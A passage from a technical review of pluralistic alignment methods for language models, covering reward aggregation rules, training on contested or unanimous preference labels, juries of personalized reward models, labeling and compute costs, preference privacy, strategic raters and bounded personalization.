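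A developer with one trained policy per type could therefore, in principle, change the weights without further training. But language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and combining the policies' probabilities at each token only approximates this formula for whole responses.

### Why comparisons favor weighted averages

Shirali and colleagues object to max–min training because comparisons reveal each type's rewards only up to an added constant. With only the detailed and brief answers from the example above, one type's rewards are 4 and 0 and the other's are 0 and 4, so the max–min policy gives each answer half the time. Adding 4 to both of the second type's rewards doesn't change its raters' choices, because the gap between the answers is still 4. But the first type is then never better off than the second, so the max–min policy gives only detailed answers.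 A policy that maximizes the average reward doesn't change, because the average rises by the same amount for both answers.

The general argument is short. Let f be a rule that turns the list of types' rewards for a response into one score. A policy trained with a drift penalty depends only on the gaps between scores, so these gaps must stay the same when any list of constants c is added to the rewards:

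f(a + c) − f(b + c) = f(a) − f(b).

If we set b to zero and write g(a) for f(a) − f(0), we get g(a + c) = g(a) + g(c). The only continuous functions with this property are linear, so f must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant. This excludes max–min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues state the condition in terms of rankings, which would also allow a nonlinear increasing function of a weighted sum, such as its cube. Requiring the same policy rules out these nonlinear functions.

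The argument assumes that developers don't know the constants, which they could determine from ratings of single responses against a shared standard. It also assumes that they know the scale of each type's rewards, which requires assuming that every type is equally reliable. If the scales were unknown too, no average that gives weight to more than one type would be safe, since tripling one type's rewards could reverse the result. Averaging is therefore better founded than max–min training, but it also rests on an assumption that developers cannot check with comparisons.

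The theorem also assumes that the rule f uses only the rewards of the response it is scoring. Shirali and colleagues note that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to Borda count, which compares each response with others. Max–min training can also fall outside the theorem if it measures each type's gain over the starting model. The added constants then cancel, and the policy in the example again gives each answer half the time. But the developer has to justify the choice of baseline, because a starting model that already favors one type would build that advantage into the baseline.

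The case for prioritizing the worst-off is moral. If 95 percent of raters gain 0.6 from a response and 5 percent lose 10, the average still rises by 0.07. Someone may reasonably think that many small gains don't justify a serious loss to a few. Chakraborty and colleagues appeal to the egalitarian principle that society should maximize the welfare of its worst-off members. Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

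With comparison data, raising those weights openly is safer than max–min training, whose result depends on how the model groups raters into types. Max–min training doesn't protect a minority that the model merges into a larger type, and a few careless raters could determine the policy if the model gives them their own type.

### Training directly on contested pairs

A developer who wants to maximize average reward across raters cannot rely on direct preference optimization with ordinary comparisons, which follows Borda count instead. Shirali and colleagues ask whether better data would help. They consider a setting where rater types are equally common and one rater of each type labels every pair.

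They find a loss that leads to the right policy with unlimited data, and it uses only unanimous pairs. Suppose three types have reward gaps of 3, −1 and 1 in favor of response A, an average of 1. All three choose A with probability 0.953 × 0.269 × 0.731, or 18.7 percent, and all three choose B with probability 0.9 percent. Among unanimous pairs, A therefore wins 95.3 percent of the time, which is σ(3). In general, the chance that a unanimous vote favors A is

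σ(K · average reward gap),

where K is the number of types. The loss is the usual one for direct preference optimization with this factor of K added.

In the example, 80 percent of the votes are not unanimous and go unused. If ten types all chose at random, only one pair in 512 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every contested pair, provided the loss depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give them. This is because many combinations of reward gaps have the same average, and the loss must lead to the same answer for all of them. With more than three types, that is possible only if contested pairs do not influence the policy.

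They tested the loss on both reward models and policies in the HH-RLHF simulation described earlier, where three types of rater prefer different lengths.

| Model | One anonymous label per pair | Unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The figures show how often each model ordered test pairs correctly by average reward. The policy's ordering is based on how much training raised each response's probability. Unanimous labels improved both models by 4.3 points, or 368 test pairs. To get these labels, the researchers sampled new votes from the simulated raters until all three agreed, which real raters would not do. They didn't discard any pairs, so the gain shows the value of better labels without the effect of losing data.

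One way to use all the data is to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel each pair according to the average. Any direct method can then train on the new labels. This requires enough data to learn each type's reward model. Shirali and colleagues recommend this as a practical solution, but the percentages in the table come from the loss for unanimous labels, not from relabeling.

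The approximate correction is less demanding because it needs only two labels from the same person. In a simulation with 40 possible responses, two responses on either side of the middle had the highest average reward. Ordinary direct preference optimization favored the middle, while the corrected version favored those two.

### Keeping or merging contested ratings

Discarding contested examples can remove much of a small dataset. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of handling disagreement in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 artificial intelligence conference. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response for toxicity and four other qualities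 on five-point scales, and their scores differed in about 85 percent of cases.

The researchers prepared five versions of the toxicity ratings and trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each using direct preference optimization. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses.

| Training ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
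| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Compared with majority voting, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more and averaging the ratings reduced it 45 percent more, so most of the benefit did not require keeping the ratings separate. If two raters strongly disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, a majority vote discards the third rating, while an average shifts toward it.

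The amount of data may explain some of the differences. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings, but only about 260 responses would have had unanimous ratings. The poor result for unanimous ratings does not contradict Shirali and colleagues' theorem, which assumes unlimited data and one rater from every type. Quantity is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, since both reduce each response to at most one rating, although many responses have no majority when three raters choose among five scores.

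Ali and colleagues also trained models on ratings from particular groups. Using women's ratings instead of men's lowered the toxicity score by 0.035. This was less than half the difference between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote. The sample included few conservatives, older people or gender minorities.

A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that the model served its raters better, because nobody asked the groups whether they preferred the resulting responses. The researchers checked the automatic scores against two experts on 50 responses and found 85 percent agreement, but a single judge's standard cannot show how different groups would see the same response.

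### Deploying several policies

A developer can avoid forcing one compromise on everyone by training several policies on a calibrated set of reward functions. Halpern and colleagues name three ways to use these policies. In the balanced version, every policy answers, and the system can combine the answers into a consensus statement. In the steerable version, the system matches a policy to the user's stated preference. In the distributional version, the system picks a policy at random according to the weights.

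Choosing at random keeps answers varied across many requests, which is useful for stories or brainstorming, but it serves individual users poorly. If 60 percent of users want short answers and 40 percent want long ones, choosing at random in those proportions gives users what they want 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving short answers would satisfy 60 percent of users, and perfect steering would satisfy everyone.

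Steering also requires someone to work out how each policy behaves before users can choose one, because the reward functions have no labels. All three uses require storing several policies, and the balanced version has to run all of them. Halpern and colleagues favor small sets for this reason, and because they worry that tailoring a policy to every individual could create echo chambers.

### Pareto-optimal learning with hidden context

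Another way to build a set of policies is to treat each comparison as a separate goal, which a policy meets if it gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. When raters disagree, no policy can meet every goal. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy meets all the goals it meets and at least one more. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove that the best policy for each group of like-minded raters is Pareto-optimal if there is no labeling noise. They therefore search for a varied set of Pareto-optimal policies without knowing who belongs to which group.

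The search uses a procedure called lexicase selection:

1. Start with a pool of random policies or reward functions.
2. Put the comparisons in a random order.
3. Keep only the candidates that get the first comparison right, then apply the next comparison to those that remain. If no remaining candidate gets a comparison right, skip it.
4. When one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, save a survivor.
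5. Repeat with new random orders to fill a new pool, add small random changes to its members, and start again.

Comparisons early in the order have the most influence. If the first comparison comes from a rater who likes short answers, selection removes the candidates that favor long ones. An order that starts with a rater who likes long answers does the opposite. Repeating the selection with different orders can therefore preserve both tastes, whereas a single average would blend them.

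Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report better results than their baselines in simulated navigation and robotics, and in a language task with unlabeled preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each candidate is a complete reward function or policy, so it represents one consistent view across responses, which is an advantage over distributional reward models.

The theorem shows that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal, but a Pareto-optimal policy may not suit any group. Suppose some comparisons test length and others test humor, and raters disagree about both. A policy for each of the four combinations of length and humor could be Pareto-optimal, even if every rater wants either short, funny answers or long, serious ones. Noise makes this worse, because some policy can also fit labels that raters gave by accident.

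### A jury of personalized reward models

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment leaves the policy unchanged and chooses among its responses by vote. It begins with low-rank reward modeling, as in LoRe, which gives each rater a few personal weights on shared reward functions. The policy then generates several candidate responses, a jury of personalized reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer collects a few comparisons from new people and fits their weights, keeping the shared functions fixed.

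Voting avoids the problem of unknown constants and scales, because neither affects how a juror ranks the candidates. However, a juror's strong objection counts no more than a mild one. The jury can choose only among the responses it receives, so a view missing from the language model's responses cannot win.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The shared functions were six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set by hand how much each century's people valued each one, then estimated the jurors' weights from their simulated comparisons. The estimated rewards ordered 86 to 91 percent of response pairs the same way as the true rewards.

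Juries of 30 then voted on numbered responses to three questions. Plurality counts first choices, and instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices. Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests. The table lists, by number, the response that won most often in 200 random draws of each jury.

| Jury | Voting rule | Gender equality | Marriage | Witchcraft |
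|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | All four rules | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20th century | All four rules | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 21st century | Plurality or instant runoff | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 21st century | Borda count | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 21st century | Copeland | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mixed | Plurality or instant runoff | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixed | Borda count or Copeland | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The voting rule mattered most when the jurors came from different centuries. On gender equality and marriage, rules based on first choices picked the 16th-century favorite, probably because jurors from that century agreed with one another most. Borda count and Copeland's method picked the 20th-century favorite, which may have been an acceptable compromise for more jurors. Results also varied across random draws. On marriage, the mixed jury's most common winner under instant runoff won only 41 percent of them.

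The simulation shows that the parts work together, but Freedman chose the values and how they changed. No real person judged the results. In real use, the shared functions would have to be learned from data. Freedman suggests that a diverse jury could make it harder for a policy to exploit errors in any one reward model. But all the jurors use the same functions, so an error in one function could affect many votes.

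To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes recruiting new jurors in each period and keeping only those from the last ω periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, the distance between the jury's values and the population's is at most

estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2.

A longer window provides more jurors but includes older views. With δ = 0.1, the last term is 0.2 for a window of five periods and 0.45 for ten. The bound covers only changes that the original reward functions can express. If people come to care about something none of those functions captures, new weights cannot represent it, and the developer has to learn new functions from fresh data.

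## Costs in data, computing, privacy and safety

Keeping up with changing values takes a steady supply of new labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a public reward model and its data, estimates that each human-labeled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70. At that price, 10,000 labels would cost $1,000 to $7,000. What a project can learn about disagreement from those labels depends on how it divides them among pairs and raters.

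### What 10,000 labels buy

| Design | Pairs | Labels per pair | Linked labels per rater | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label per pair | 10,000 | 1 | None | Single score |
| Four anonymous labels per pair | 2,500 | 4 | None | Distributional models, calibrated sets |
| 500 raters with 20 pairs each, no overlap | 10,000 | 1 | 20 | Mixtures, shared functions with personal weights |
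| 500 raters with 20 pairs each, four raters per pair | 2,500 | 4 | 20 | All of these, with fewer distinct pairs |

The second design becomes the fourth if the project gives each rater 20 pairs and keeps a pseudonymous identifier with each label. This doesn't raise the labeling cost, but it creates a privacy risk. Twenty choices can be enough to fit a few personal weights, but the tests on PRISM suggest that they are too few to train a separate reward model for each rater.

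Repeated labels reduce the variety of pairs. Suppose a developer wants to know how often raters prefer the longer response, averaged over many pairs. Write p for the vote share on a pair and v for the variance of p across pairs. With N labels in total and m labels per pair, the variance of the estimated average is

(m · v + E[p(1 − p)]) / N.

If the average share is 50 percent and v, the variance of the share across pairs, is 0.04, the typical error in the estimated average with 10,000 labels is 0.50 percentage points at one label per pair and 0.61 at four. This loss of precision is small, and estimating v requires more than one label per pair.

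Four votes still give little information about how divided the population is on any single pair. Four raters will all agree 12.5 percent of the time when the population is evenly split, and at least one will dissent 34 percent of the time when 90 percent of the population agrees.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured the value of repeated labels on three datasets in which several people labeled the emotion in each item. On one of them, IEMOCAP, the first additional label reduced log loss by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. Spreading a fixed labeling budget evenly over items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons. This supports collecting a few labels on each of many response pairs rather than many labels on fewer pairs, although preferences between long responses may behave differently.

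The number of raters matters too. Among 500 raters, about ten would share a taste held by 2 percent of the population. If 100 raters labeled 100 pairs each, only about two would share it, but the typical error in estimating how often one rater picks the longer response would fall from 11 percentage points to 5. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for panels of judges. Adding judges improved the ranking when comparisons were plentiful, but could make it worse when they were scarce, because each judge contributed too little data.

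Testing the finished models may require even more people. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for DICES, a conversational safety dataset, rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for raters' behavior across items.

Distributional models also need anchor labels, which set the scale of the rewards. Fang and colleagues found that using half of their anchor labels worked nearly as well as using all of them. Their error bound has separate terms for anchor labels and comparisons, so collecting more comparisons cannot make up for having very few anchor labels.

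### Synthetic judgments as a substitute

Relabeling an existing dataset several times is often too expensive, which is why Padmakumar and colleagues used ten judgments per pair from Llama-3 70B instead. If s of n judgments favor response A, the pair's margin is

m = |s − n/2| / (n/2).

A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and an even split gives 0. The training loss subtracts the margin from the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so a larger margin requires a larger gap.

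The formula ignores which response the language model's judgments favor. If a person chose A but nine of the ten judgments favor B, the margin is 0.8, and training pushes harder toward A than it would if the judgments were evenly split. The formula therefore counts the pair as having little disagreement, even though the person and the language model clearly disagree.

The correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimates of the vote rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM pairs but fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on pairs from the question-answering dataset WebGPT. Each figure comes from only 25 pairs. Padmakumar and colleagues also warn that synthetic labels could misrepresent groups of users in ways that are hard to see.

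Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared sampling ten answers from a language model with asking it directly what proportion of people would choose a label. They tested both methods on HelpSteer2 preferences, hate speech and three kinds of emotion label. Asking for the proportion predicted the variance of human labels better in 95 percent of 120 matched comparisons, but sampling was usually better at predicting the majority's choice.

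Even the better method did poorly on preferences. On HelpSteer2, the highest correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23. Models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers did even worse where people were most divided, beating ordinary chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that those from the reasoning models were usually based on the assumption that everyone would apply the labeling guidelines the same way.

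Human labels helped on some tasks. Small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on human vote shares reached a correlation of 0.55 on hate speech, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. On HelpSteer2 the small models' correlation was close to zero, but they predicted vote shares more accurately on the most contested pairs, with average errors of 9 to 11 points, compared with 18 for the best large model. Those pairs had splits such as 3–2 or 2–2, so always predicting 50 percent would give an error of about 10 points at most. The small models may have learned little more than to predict a near-even split.

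These language models are all old now, and newer ones may predict disagreement better, but a developer would still need some repeated human votes to check. The simulated participants in PRISM-X predicted average preferences far better than individual ones, which is a reason for caution.

### Computing and storage

Predicting a spread of rewards adds almost no computation. The mean-and-variance model needs one more output head than an ordinary reward model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama represents each response as 4,096 numbers, so the second head adds about 4,096 parameters. Separate models need far more computation and memory. At two bytes per parameter, one 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, and a set of eight takes 128.

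| Design | What the developer stores | Work per response | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra output head | One reward model | About the same as a single score | One run |
| k heads on one reward model | One reward model | About the same as a single score | One run for each policy |
| k separate reward models | k reward models | k scores | One run for each policy |
| k separate policies | k policies | One answer, or k if every policy responds | k runs |
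| One conditioned policy | One policy and a code for each user | One answer | One run that must cover many kinds of user |

Storing a latent code for each user takes far less space than storing a separate reward model for each. A code of 1,024 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, so codes for a million users would fit in 2 gigabytes. A million separate 16-gigabyte reward models would take 16 million gigabytes. Giving each user a small add-on module that changes only a few parameters of a shared model can greatly reduce that figure, but the total still grows with every user.

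Kim and Kim measured the cost of training VPL and their own method, SPL, on UltraFeedback-P with four rater types.

| Language model | Method | GPU hours | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | VPL | 13.4 | 6.25 GB |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SPL | 13.6 | 6.65 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VPL | 23.8 | 11.37 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPL | 23.9 | 11.76 GB |

SPL's extra encoder steps add less than 2 percent to the run time. If a GPU cost $3 an hour, the smaller SPL run would cost about $40, far less than the price of 10,000 human labels.

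These figures don't include a Bradley–Terry model for comparison, the repeated runs needed to choose settings, or any policy training. The memory figures can't be for ordinary full fine-tuning, because the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model alone take 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Each new user also has to spend time comparing responses before the model can adapt, which Kim and Kim acknowledge may feel burdensome.

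### What stored preferences reveal

A record of one person's choices can be sensitive even without a name, especially when the conversations concern values or politics, as many in PRISM do. A latent code hides the original text, but it has to contain information about the person's preferences to be useful. A collapsed code, which is the same for everyone, contains no such information and so can't personalize the reward model. If preferences correlate with a trait such as gender or political views, someone with access to a person's informative code may be able to infer the trait.

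The closest evidence on privacy comes from recommender systems. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites several studies in which users' ratings, or the vectors that represent users, revealed private attributes. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports inferring gender with 65 percent accuracy on the music dataset LastFM-1k and 68 percent on another dataset. If 60 percent of users were men, always guessing "man" would be right 60 percent of the time, so figures like these can reflect a small leak. A reward model's vector for a user could reveal more than music preferences do if it represents preferences about political or medical answers, or less if it mostly represents a taste for short responses.

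A trained model can also leak information. In a membership inference attack, someone tests whether a particular example was in the training data. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) found that preference data are vulnerable to such attacks, and that how vulnerable they are depends on factors such as model size and task difficulty.

Differential privacy limits both risks by adding randomness to training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one protected contribution. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results O,

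Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

In differential privacy, a small ε means that one contribution can barely change the result. The protection depends on what counts as one contribution. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) protects a single dialogue pair, which is not enough if a rater supplied 20 pairs that reveal the same trait.

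Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect all of a person's labels together. They first examine a simple method that flips labels at random. If each person supplies m labels, the method can keep each label unchanged with a probability of only

σ(ε/m).

With ε = 3, the privacy mechanism leaves 95 percent of labels unchanged when each person gives one, but only 54 percent when each person gives 20, close to the 50 percent expected from random labels. The error bound grows with the square root of m, the number of labels per person, although more labels should make a model more accurate.

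The proposed alternative, AUP-RLHF, averages the training signal from each person's labels and adds noise to the combined signal. Its error bound shrinks as each person contributes more labels, and it beat other methods with user-level privacy on sentiment and summarization tasks. But it keeps the noise low partly by removing people whose training signals are outliers, and where tastes really differ, those could well be the people a pluralistic model is supposed to represent. The theory also assumes one reward function for everyone and treats prompts as public, whereas PRISM participants and users of assistants write their own prompts.

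Differential privacy can protect the shared part of a reward model, but not a person's own code or weights, which must depend heavily on that person's choices. The developer has to protect these in other ways, such as restricting access or deleting them on request. Low-rank models have so few personal weights that a user's device could store the choices and fit the weights itself.

### Raters who vote strategically

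Raters who know how a reward model combines their choices may have a reason to lie. Suppose five raters compare responses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. In a Borda count that gives a response one point each time a rater ranks it above another, A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none.

| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
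| Two raters claim to prefer C to A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |

The two raters get their favorite by pretending to like C, a response nobody wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ordinary reward models give raters this incentive because they rank responses by Borda count. The lie would not work if a majority vote decided each pair, since A still beats both B and C by three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* therefore suggests such voting rules, along with modeling the differences between raters, though neither removes every opportunity to lie.

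Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. They show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximizes average reward is strategyproof. When the method maximizes average reward, a single strategic rater among k can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that no one cares about.

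Raters can also gain by lying under max–min training. In the earlier example, the majority's rewards for detailed, medium and brief answers were 4, 2.5 and 0, the minority's were 0, 2.5 and 4, and honest labels led the policy to give the medium answer. Suppose the minority instead chooses as if its reward for the medium answer were only 2, so that its members pick the brief answer over the medium one 88 percent of the time instead of 82 percent. The policy then gives the brief answer one time in nine, and the minority's true average reward rises from 2.5 to 2.67. Such a small change in the minority's choices would be very hard to detect.

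Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, in which raters cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options.

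One proposed compromise estimates each rater's reward weights separately and takes the median of each weight. If five raters have weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on brevity, both the average and the median are 1. If the last rater pretends to have a weight of 50, the average rises to 10.4 but the median stays at 1. Under further assumptions, including that the policy can adjust every feature independently, raters can gain little by lying, and that gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

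Using the median stops one person from exaggerating, but it also prevents a small group from showing how much it needs something. If 20 percent of students strongly want information about the Pell Grant and the rest don't care, the median weight on that information is zero.

Personalization weakens the incentive to lie if a person's choices affect only the answers that person gets, because lying just makes those answers worse. But most personalized models also learn shared reward functions from everyone's choices, and a jury still combines its members' rankings into one decision. A user could also imitate another type of rater to get responses that the system would otherwise withhold. These results show what strategic raters could do but don't measure how often they do it. A paid crowdworker with no interest in the final model has little to gain from lying, but an organized group that rates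 political answers in a public chatbot might gain a lot.

### Errors, flattery and one-sided answers

A model that preserves disagreement also preserves raters' mistakes. If half the raters miss a false claim in a response, a mixture model may treat them as a group that prefers that response. Removing outlier reward functions helps only when few raters share the error.

Some sincerely held preferences are harmful, but there is little evidence so far that personalization does more harm than pooled training. In the tests described earlier, separate reward models kept more of their safety accuracy than pooled ones, and PRISM-X could not show whether personalization added to the increase in flattery.

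Personalization can also turn a slight leaning into one-sided information, because a policy with a small drift penalty exaggerates small reward gaps. If a user picks answers that support a car ban 62 percent of the time, a policy that starts out neutral will favor support by about 150 to 1 at τ = 0.1. This pushes users further toward the side they already prefer, and they may never see the other one. A pooled reward model also exaggerates small gaps, but it pushes all users toward the same side.

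In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose limiting how users can personalize a model. National and international law would set the outer limits, the organization providing the model could add its own rules, and users could adapt the model within both.

A low-rank reward model shows how such a limit could work. LoRe's personal weights can't be negative, so a user can ignore a shared function that rewards safety but can't reverse it. PReF allows negative weights, so a user could reverse it. A developer could also require a minimum weight on safety. Suppose a harmful response scores 3 points higher than a safe one on detail and 4 points lower on safety. With weights of 0.9 on detail and 0.1 on safety, the harmful response scores 2.3 points higher overall. If the minimum safety weight were 0.5, leaving 0.5 for detail, it would score 0.5 points lower. But a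 harmful response that was 5 points better on detail, with the same safety gap, would still score higher. A fixed safety threshold that every response must pass before personal rewards count would prevent this, if the safety scores were accurate.

Any such limit imposes someone's values on users who disagree, but a single reward model does too, often less visibly. HH-RLHF depended heavily on a few crowdworkers at one stage, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* relied on fewer than 20 trained annotators. The developers also chose the instructions, the responses to compare and the way to combine the votes. An explicit limit at least lets people see and dispute the decision, and they probably will, because raters disagree about safety as well as style.
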